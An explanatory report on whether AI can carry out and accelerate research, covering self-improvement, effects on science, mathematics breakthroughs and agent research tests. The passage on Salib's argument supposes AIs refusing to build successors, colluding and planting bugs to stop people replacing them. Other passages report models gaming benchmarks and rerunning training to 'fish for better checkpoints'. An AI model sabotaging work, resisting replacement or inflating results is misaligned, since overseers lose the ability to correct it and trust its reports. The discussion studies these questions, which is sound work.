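Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, thinks the whole idea is "nonsense". He told Live Science that computer systems have been improving themselves through feedback for decades, and that doing the research for a more powerful successor is much harder. To keep improving itself, an AI would have to enhance its training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world.

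One reply on hardware is that AI can get more out of existing chips. Ball says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that human researchers already make each leading company's training about four times more efficient every year. AI can also help design chips. Business Standard describes a startup, Ricursive Intelligence, that wants to use AI to cut chip design time from one or two years to a few days.

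Favaro and Clark accept that chip production or the power grid could hold AI back. A finished design still has to be manufactured, and a data center still needs electricity. But these bottlenecks, like others, would slow progress whether or not any human researchers were left.

Bentley's point about testing is harder to answer. Hassabis makes a similar point, that most real situations, unlike games, mathematics and code, give no immediate signal of whether an action succeeded. An AI company can quickly find out whether a new model writes better code, but finding out whether it gives better advice to people with a chronic illness could take years. A model could also raise its benchmark scores by exploiting flaws in the tests, and after several rounds its developers might have a system that was much better at passing tests but not much better at anything else.

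Developers can learn from what happens when customers use a released model, though this takes time. It also depends on having users, but a company could need millions of users without employing any human researchers.

### Would an AI want to build its successor?

An AI that could build a better version of itself might have reasons not to, though many people who worry about AI assume it would. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that being smarter helps with almost any goal, so AIs that can improve themselves probably will. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) argues that a more capable AI would be dangerous to its predecessor for the same reasons it would be dangerous to people. Its goals might conflict with its maker's, and it would be better at getting what it wanted.

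An AI could try to avoid this by training its successor with the same rewards that shaped its own goals. Salib thinks this would often fail, because training does not reliably produce the intended goal. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves.

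Salib imagines an AI that learns to value bending metal because people reward it for making paper clips. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward, but the successor finds that casting clips is more efficient and learns to value casting instead. The new model would give people the paper clips they wanted, but it would be the old model's rival for the world's metal. Making an exact copy might be no safer for the old model, since two AIs that each want to bend as much metal as possible themselves would also compete for it.

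Some theoretical work supports Salib's concern. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) concludes that a self-modifying agent that makes imperfect choices may drift from its original goals exponentially fast. Salib doubts that an AI could notice such a change and stop in time without first solving the problem of how to read goals from a network's weights.

He therefore expects AI to understand the danger before it can improve itself, and to be able to improve itself before it knows how to control a successor's goals. If so, an AI of roughly human ability would refuse to go further until it had learned to control those goals, and progress would level off for a time. A few such AIs might work together to stop people from building better ones, perhaps by planting bugs in their code. They would have an extra motive, because people are likely to stop running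 an old model once they have a better one.

Salib's argument applies to AIs that pursue goals of their own. He acknowledges that people could improve AI using more tool-like systems, or without any help from AI. So far, models have shown little sign of the reluctance he predicts. He notes that GPT-4, a 2023 model, could already explain why a more powerful AI might threaten an existing one. Its successors have nevertheless helped to build newer models. He could reply that none of them yet has goals that it would protect by refusing to help.

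Favaro and Clark also say future models might be wise enough to stop development if they cannot make it safe. A company whose AI refused to build a successor would have to go back to human researchers or train a model that would build one.

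## The view that AI can weaken human innovation without replacing it

AI could also make people worse at research while leaving them in charge of it. On this view, scientists who use AI publish more, but they crowd into the same topics, lose skills they no longer practice and train fewer successors. Using AI may still be the right choice for each scientist, who gets the benefits but shares the harms with everyone else.

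### More papers without more progress

In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish scientific production, such as the number of papers, from progress, which means understanding the world better. Production has grown for decades because universities and funders reward publication, but progress has not kept up. Bloom and his co-authors found that research productivity is falling, which fits this pattern. AI makes papers much easier to produce, so it could widen the gap between production and progress.

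AI could also slow progress directly. Scientists with little training in machine learning can now use it, and they may make mistakes they don't recognize. Narayanan and Kapoor's own review found such mistakes in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. AI can also improve a prediction without improving the theory behind it. Astronomers who believed the planets circled the Earth kept their predictions accurate by adding extra loops to the orbits. An AI that was good at choosing loops might have kept the wrong theory in use for longer.

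Brand (*Where is the acceleration of science?*, 2026) looked for signs of faster progress in a large online archive of research papers. The number of papers had grown fastest in AI, where titles and abstracts had become more alike since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Papers contained no more figures, tables or theorems than before, and errors in theorems were no rarer. Counts like these are a poor measure of how important the results were. Brand also published the analysis in June 2026, before AI companies announced most of that year's major results in mathematics.

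### Does AI narrow science?

The largest study of the question is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in Nature in 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where researchers often develop AI methods instead of applying them.

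The researchers trained a language model to recognize from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the papers. "AI" here includes decades of older machine learning as well as recent chatbots. Human experts independently labeled a sample of papers, and the model's labels matched theirs well, scoring 0.875 on a scale where 1 means it found every AI paper and raised no false alarms.

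Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Early-career scientists who used AI took an expected 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't.

Hao and colleagues measured breadth by using another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then drew equal-sized batches of AI papers and other papers from each field and measured how widely each batch spread. The spread of the AI batches was typically 4.63% smaller. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 smaller fields.

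AI papers also led to less engagement among scientists. Hao and colleagues found that papers citing the same earlier work cited one another 22% less often when that work used AI. They describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many scientists work on the same popular finding without building on each other's work, and sometimes duplicate it. The best explanation they found was that AI works well where data is plentiful, so scientists who use it move to those areas. Differences in funding or in a topic's original popularity explained almost nothing.

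The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers from the same fields, not science today with science before AI. AI papers were too small a share of the total to have narrowed science much by themselves. The worry is that science would narrow if most research came to look like them. Some of the gap may also come from the measure, because papers that share a method share vocabulary. A batch of papers that all used electron microscopes might look narrow too.

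The career advantages are even harder to interpret, because talented or well-funded scientists may have taken up AI first. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

AI users in the career analysis could also look unusually productive even if AI had done nothing for them. The analysis counted scientists as AI users if they had published an AI paper at any point, and people who publish a lot have more chances to do so. Suppose a random 1% of papers used AI. Someone with 30 papers would have a 26% chance of counting as an AI user, compared with 1% for someone with a single paper.

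*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) reports more hopeful results. Papers using AI tended to be more novel and to receive more citations, both soon after publication and in the long run. Papers whose authors had adapted AI to the concepts of their own field did well on both measures. Both studies can be right, because a hundred laboratories could each publish something new about the same well-documented proteins while hardly anybody studied the others.

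### Does AI make people's ideas more alike?

Experiments can avoid some of these problems because the experimenters decide who uses AI. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalyzed experiments in which some people brainstormed with ChatGPT and others without it. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among the people with ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with somebody else's, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". People without ChatGPT produced a much wider range of ideas. The original experiments had found that ChatGPT made individual ideas more creative, so each person had a reason to use it.

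Persuasion's *The real reason science is broken* describes a similar pattern in more than 2,000 college admissions essays. Each additional essay by a person added more new ideas than one by AI, and the gap grew with the number of essays. The comparison was between people and AI working alone, so it applies to AI users only to the extent that they accept the AI's suggestions.

Inventing a toy is very different from running a research program. Scientists spend years on a problem, know what their rivals are doing and have strong reasons to do something different. They can also ask an AI for unusual ideas or use several models. But if most of them take advice from the same few models, their ideas could still become more alike.

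### Does using AI weaken skills?

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and noticed a pattern. This didn't lead to a proof, but when a teacher covered the topic years later, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have. A child who asks an AI about the theorem today can get a correct explanation in seconds and may never try to prove it.

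Bastani and colleagues tested this kind of loss in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam, which they took without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints prepared with teachers instead of full answers did about as well on the exam as those who had practiced without AI.

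Adults learning on the job can have the same trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. The engineers who had an AI assistant finished only slightly sooner, and they averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. Engineers who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who let it write the code.

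It is harder to show that experts lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop.

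None of these experiments measured research taste, which takes years to acquire. They do suggest that the harm depends largely on how people use AI, and that a tool designed to teach can avoid most of it. Losing a skill matters only if somebody still needs it. Few people can find their longitude from the stars, but they rarely need to because satellites do it for them. Researchers who are expected to judge AI's work, however, still need much of the knowledge they would have gained by doing that work themselves.

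### Will there be fewer young researchers?

Hao and colleagues found that the average AI paper had 1.99 junior scientists, defined as those who had not yet led a project, compared with 2.89 on other papers. AI papers therefore had 31% fewer junior scientists, but only 11% fewer established ones. Junior scientists do much of the technical work, such as running experiments and analyzing data, so their tasks are the ones AI is most likely to take over.

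This is weak evidence about hiring, because it counts people per paper. If laboratories using AI published 45% more papers, their total number of junior authorships could be the same even with fewer per paper. Computational projects may also have needed fewer people than laboratory work long before AI could do any of a student's work, and most of the data predate ChatGPT.

Better employment data exist for other kinds of work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to study the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in those occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. The finding may not apply to doctoral students, because a university decides whether to take one on for different reasons, such as whether it has won a grant.

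Young researchers could also find it harder to make their names. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* describes how a young mathematician, Stadlmann, published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers. Within days, several AI companies announced numerically stronger results. The mathematician Terence Tao was relieved that she had published first, but he feared for the future of the discipline. A student who starts on a famous problem now has to consider whether a company will solve it before the thesis is done.

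### The dispute in mathematics

Mathematicians are having this argument sooner than most scientists because AI can already solve major open problems in their field. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, issued *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026. Tao signed it and posted it on his blog. According to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months before.

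The medalists object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, though they do not deny that AI can solve them. They see solving a problem as only a means of understanding mathematics better. In the past, a solution usually brought new methods, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until they could go into a textbook, and students learned by working on problems of their own. The medalists fear that if companies produce answers faster than people can absorb them, the answers could "destroy fertile ground". They also accept that AI could improve mathematical understanding, and think the outcome depends largely on the people who control it.

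People who hold this view worry about cases like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Internazionale's *L'ipotesi di Riemann e le ia per la matematica* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published the proof in November as 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London pointed out that mathematicians did not yet know why the theorem was true. Five days later, other Anthropic staff working with Claude had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and three mathematicians had started a project to rewrite it for human readers. AI can therefore help explain proofs too, though 76,000 lines is still far too much for most people to follow.

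Even a written paper may not explain the proof that the computer checked. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as both a paper and a computer-checked version. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the checked code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

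More than 7,200 people had signed the medalists' statement by September 16, but some mathematicians disagree with it. Gowers, a Fields medalist himself, declined to sign even though he agrees there is a crisis. He writes that some mathematicians want to understand in order to solve problems, rather than the other way around, and he doesn't want to tell them that their motives are wrong. His own group at Cambridge was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models have now succeeded without those insights.

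Two other critics object in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have long relied on results they don't fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but blames mathematicians' own institutions. For decades, universities have judged people by how many papers they publish, so he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them.

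Doğan's point is probably the most useful for other sciences, because universities can act on it whatever AI companies do. If a department hired people partly for how well they explain other people's results, young mathematicians would have a reason to do the work the medalists fear losing.

### Who gets the credit?

Scientists get jobs and pay partly through credit for their work, so disputes about authorship are also about who can make a career in research. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, reserves authorship for people. It also states that AI models often fail to cite the human work they draw on, as The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* explains.

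Companies have set their own authorship practices. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers without authors' names, according to Revue21's *Maths et IA*. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on his own website and said he had found it by working with Claude. Some mathematicians refused to sign the Leiden Declaration because they think an AI that produces a valid proof can deserve authorship. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the declaration's position but calls it a political choice that does not follow from the meaning of the word "author".

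Readers often cannot tell what AI contributed to a paper. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) examined 152 new papers in two areas of mathematics from one week in September. Of these, 53 (35%) included a statement that AI was used for the mathematics, and 85 had no statement about AI. De Bie thinks the true share that used AI is probably higher than 35%. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) calls for journals and conferences to require detailed statements.

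Disclosure would not settle disputes over who had an idea first. In September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Alpöge released AI-assisted work on equations related to the Navier–Stokes problem, hours before OpenAI announced its solution. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after hearing about the pair's research and copying their approach. OpenAI denied having had access to their work, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that Buckmaster also said OpenAI had pressed him not to credit Alpöge.

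Whoever is right, researchers may become more secretive if they think a rumor is enough to make a company assign thousands of AI agents to their problem. Mathematicians have traditionally discussed unfinished ideas at conferences, and students learn a great deal from those conversations.

### Could the harm be temporary?

People have worried about new tools before. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* recalls that Socrates thought writing would weaken people's memories, and that calculators caused similar alarm. Mathematicians kept doing mathematics and calculated faster. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because calculators could not choose the next problem or write the proof.

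A better reason to think the narrowing could pass is that AI can produce data. If scientists cluster where data are plentiful, AI that produces data should spread them out again. AlphaFold seems to have done this by supplying structures for proteins that biologists used to neglect. Hao and colleagues want more AI that helps scientists make new observations, not just analyze existing data. They also found that papers citing an AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than papers citing other work, so AI findings do not seem to be dead ends.

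AI may also let more people into research. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that scientists posted more papers after they apparently started using AI to write. The increase was especially large for researchers at Asian institutions, probably because many had struggled to write in English. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematics should aim to increase public knowledge, whether people or AI make the discoveries. He wants to protect people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved just to preserve a familiar way of working.

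AI can help people produce research that they aren't able to judge. Sang-il Oum, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, complains in 정's *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (2026) about the growing number of papers by people outside mathematics who used AI to settle a small question and don't understand the answer. *Does artificial intelligence advance science?* suggests that experienced researchers may get more out of AI because they are better at choosing directions and interpreting results. In 2025 MIT disavowed a much-cited study that had seemed to confirm this, Aidan Toner-Rodgers's 2024 paper on AI in a materials laboratory, saying it had no confidence in the data or the research. If experience does make the difference, outsiders will need a way to get it, and so will the students whose practice problems AI can now solve.

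## Can AI carry out original research on its own?

How much researchers' experience will matter depends partly on how much original research AI can do by itself, and the evidence differs sharply between fields. AI solved several famous mathematics problems between May and November 2026. But in machine learning, which AI would have to master to design its own successors, agents given a week and a generous budget have written papers that experts rejected.

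### Famous problems in mathematics

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and tilting the square into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles gives five. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, no arrangement does much better than a grid. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. It was the first time a large language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the answer.

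In October, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 math problems, most of them with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The company then posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, or about one in eleven. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. People supplied the problems, but with so little prompting they can hardly have guided the work on most of them.

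People did even less on VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, each has more than six billion terms written out in full, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Mathematicians have efficient shortcuts for the determinant. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

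Anthropic released a proof on November 23, and OpenAI released a different one about six hours later. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, a Claude model produced Anthropic's proof, wrote the accompanying paper and translated the argument into code that a computer could check. No human mathematician had checked the proof when Anthropic released it.

Another November result had a clearer division of labor. David Turturean, a researcher at the company Physical Superintelligence, built a research system around an unreleased Anthropic model and gave it the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a 2008 claim about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that the system found a complete proof on its third day and later improved it twice, while Turturean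 checked the results.

A person contributed much more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's Levent Alpöge found with Claude the same month. Alpöge chose the problem himself, long before AI could help with it. After he graduated from Harvard in 2014, he told CNN Türk that he dreamed of solving it, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

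Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogous result in an easier setting. The method relies on a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he replaced this tool with a chain of transformations and that Claude determined the chain's length. Claude suggested the square root of X, a quantity in the argument, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and that he had not yet mastered some of the mathematics it used.

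People might soon have proved the hypothesis anyway. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been sharing a proof written without AI with other mathematicians for months. He released a 900-page draft after Alpöge's announcement, but it was incomplete, and mathematicians are still working through it.

In all these cases, Riemann, Erdős, Valiant or others had asked the question long before AI answered it. Of the four stages that Agrawal and colleagues use, AI did much of the work on ideas, designs and tests. People also have decades of evidence that a famous problem is worth solving. These results are therefore little evidence of whether AI can find a good question.

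The mathematical proofs are better evidence that AI can have original ideas. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a stepping stone to the full one. Researchers who studied the proof found many familiar ideas in it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said people had toyed with these ideas but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. If a discovery is a new combination of existing ideas, as Agrawal and colleagues assume, the proof counts as one. The proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to Keating at first glance.

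AI may also be developing general methods. The day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, OpenAI released nine more papers. In one, its AI proved that multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps when n is large, and that no method can lower the exponent further. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps, so for tables with 10,000 rows the new method would need roughly a thousand times fewer steps, ignoring overheads that could be very large in practice. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that many of that week's results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. Developing a method that solves several problems is closer to the theory-building that Agrawal and colleagues thought AI struggled with in physics.

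### Open questions in machine learning

AI-written papers have passed peer review in machine learning. In 2025, one of three manuscripts by an automated system called the AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. However, a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Human reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process were repeated.

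In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) devised a more demanding test. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then asked some of each paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

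One question was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that predicts from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit to run the model, extra computing power for experiments, and web access.

The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a reject and a strong reject. Yet the agents had done all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical fault except a bug in the software that ran the agents themselves. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

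The agents struggled when those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, after weak tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called its reasoning "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

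Both agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the flaws the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft through fifteen rounds of revision. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, where a person might have started again. They stopped after spending only $1,130 and $1,235 of their credit, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

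Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approaches. Some of the researchers, including Kapoor and Narayanan, were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement was close, which they disclose. But the team repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. That agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas before it had found one worth testing at scale. The other model left most of its budget unspent, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain the results.

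*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a narrower test, in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of improving a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique that trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

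Sol's method appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, that figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seemed to come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, still failed to match SDPO, even though it was probably in their training data. The models therefore had trouble making the idea work as well as coming up with it.

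In November, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On the research tasks, models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble identifying the key findings.

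Kirgis and colleagues found similar weaknesses in older models a few months earlier, so these problems had persisted as models improved. Epoch AI's tasks were also ordinary work for its staff, and none required a breakthrough comparable to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

### Does it matter how easily people can check the answer?

The usual explanation for this contrast is that AI excels where answers are easy to check. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows logically from earlier ones. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

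Even an enormous proof can pass this test quickly. Two groups from the Lean community certified Alpöge's 17 million lines of code the day after he released them, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They also confirmed that the code stated the real Riemann hypothesis, because Lean can verify a proof without checking that it proves the intended statement. The code passed even though Alpöge described it as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", as quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

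Quick checks let a model learn by trial and error, and they also make it practical to produce many failed attempts. If an expert needed two working days to judge each of OpenAI's 4,000 attempts, one person would need more than 30 years to judge them all. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos que afectarían* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson now presumes that a proof from one of these companies is correct unless he hears otherwise, because the companies back their results with Lean certificates.

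The work needed to check a result depends on the claim as well as the field. In 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden, and anyone with the map data could add up its length. Proving that no shorter route existed took another 14 months and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026). One of Kirgis and colleagues' agents jumped to a claim of this harder kind when it concluded from six failed approaches that none could work. That conclusion needed an argument covering every possible detector, whereas one good example is enough to show that a detector works.

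Anthropic's project on weak-to-strong supervision is the best comparison with the failures in machine learning because it was in the same field. Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two researchers closed 23%. If the supervisor got 60% of answers right and the strong model's best was 80%, that would mean 79.4% for the agents and 64.6% for the researchers. After each attempt, these agents could get a score for how close they were, whereas the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

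| Task | How people judged success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Famous mathematics problems | An exact check by computer, for the proofs written in Lean | AI solved several |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | An automatic score from a trained model's performance | AI closed 97% of the gap, people 23% |
| Inventing a training method | A score that varied by chance between long training runs | AI achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's gain |
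| Two unpublished research questions | Close reading by experts | Both papers rejected |

The pattern fits the explanation, but Epoch AI's October test shows that having a score is not enough. Each measurement required a training run, and nearly identical runs could produce different scores. Both models took advantage of this by repeating runs and keeping the best results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. If a useless method's scores typically vary by about one point from run to run, the best of 20 runs will look almost two points better than the average. Repetition doesn't help in the same way with Lean, which rejects the same broken proof every time.

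There are other reasons to doubt that checking explains everything. The Xena Project reported in November that only about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code that a computer could check, so the model could do a lot of mathematics without a computer checking the final result. It may have learned to reason from checkable problems and then applied the skill to others. Nobody knows how far such skills transfer. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

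Famous mathematics problems are also unusually precise, which could explain AI's success as well as ease of checking does. The two explanations are hard to separate because a computer can check an answer only if somebody has stated the question exactly. A precise question whose answer is slow or expensive to check would help separate them. Epoch AI's October task was roughly like that, since the goal was clear but every attempt used up computing time. The models did badly, which suggests that precision alone isn't enough, though one task can't prove it.

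People have often made progress without an easy way to check their ideas. In the 3rd century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth orbits the sun. Athenians objected that the stars should then appear to shift during the year, and nobody measured that shift until 1838, as the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Michael Nielsen* recounts. Astronomers had accepted Aristarchus's idea long before then, so they must have had other ways to recognize a good theory, and these are part of research taste.

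AI might acquire the same ability if it could learn from a reliable judge of research. Kirgis and colleagues note that AI reviewers correctly rejected their agents' papers, and that a dependable reviewer's judgments could be used to train AI further. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. In Epoch AI's November test, models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests they are not yet dependable judges. A good test would be whether an AI reviewer could rank a mix of AI papers and human papers of known quality.

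The easy-checking explanation also doesn't account for why the agents responded badly to reviews that were accurate and easy to get from the start. Better reviewers might have made the problems clearer, but the agents would still have needed the judgment to abandon a week's plan and the imagination to come up with another.

### Whose idea was it?

When AI contributes to a discovery, it can be hard to tell whether the idea came from the AI or a person. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense that scientists adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

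Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

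The overlap has several possible explanations. The agents may have found the system independently, as human teams sometimes do. People at Anthropic may have known where to look and passed this on through their instructions. Claude could also have picked up the idea in training, although Anthropic's statement counts against that. In each case the agents would have found the same enzyme system in the same databases, so the discovery itself doesn't show which explanation is right.

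A record of an AI's work can help show where its ideas came from, as it did in Epoch AI's October test. GPT-6 Astra presented its training method without mentioning SDPO, and someone who read only its write-up might have credited it with a new idea. But Owen and Bye report that the model had searched the starting code for "SDPO" while working. Epoch AI could trace the idea because it had this record and already knew the human paper.

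The main evidence about who did what in the Riemann proof is Alpöge's account. He works for the company that makes Claude, but he also had an obvious reason to claim more of the credit for himself, and he gave much of it to the AI. A full record of his sessions with Claude would show who first suggested each step. It would be less useful for judging how much each suggestion mattered, because Claude's choice of length only made sense once somebody had thought of the chain.

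## Who does the research inside AI companies now

Researchers at AI companies work with AI agents all day, and the software logs what each agent does. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures based on such logs and on staff surveys, and Anthropic let an outside group inspect its internal data. An agent can run all day without producing anything useful, so the hours it works are weaker evidence of its contribution to the research than the tasks it finishes or the quality of the resulting models.

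### How much work OpenAI's agents finish

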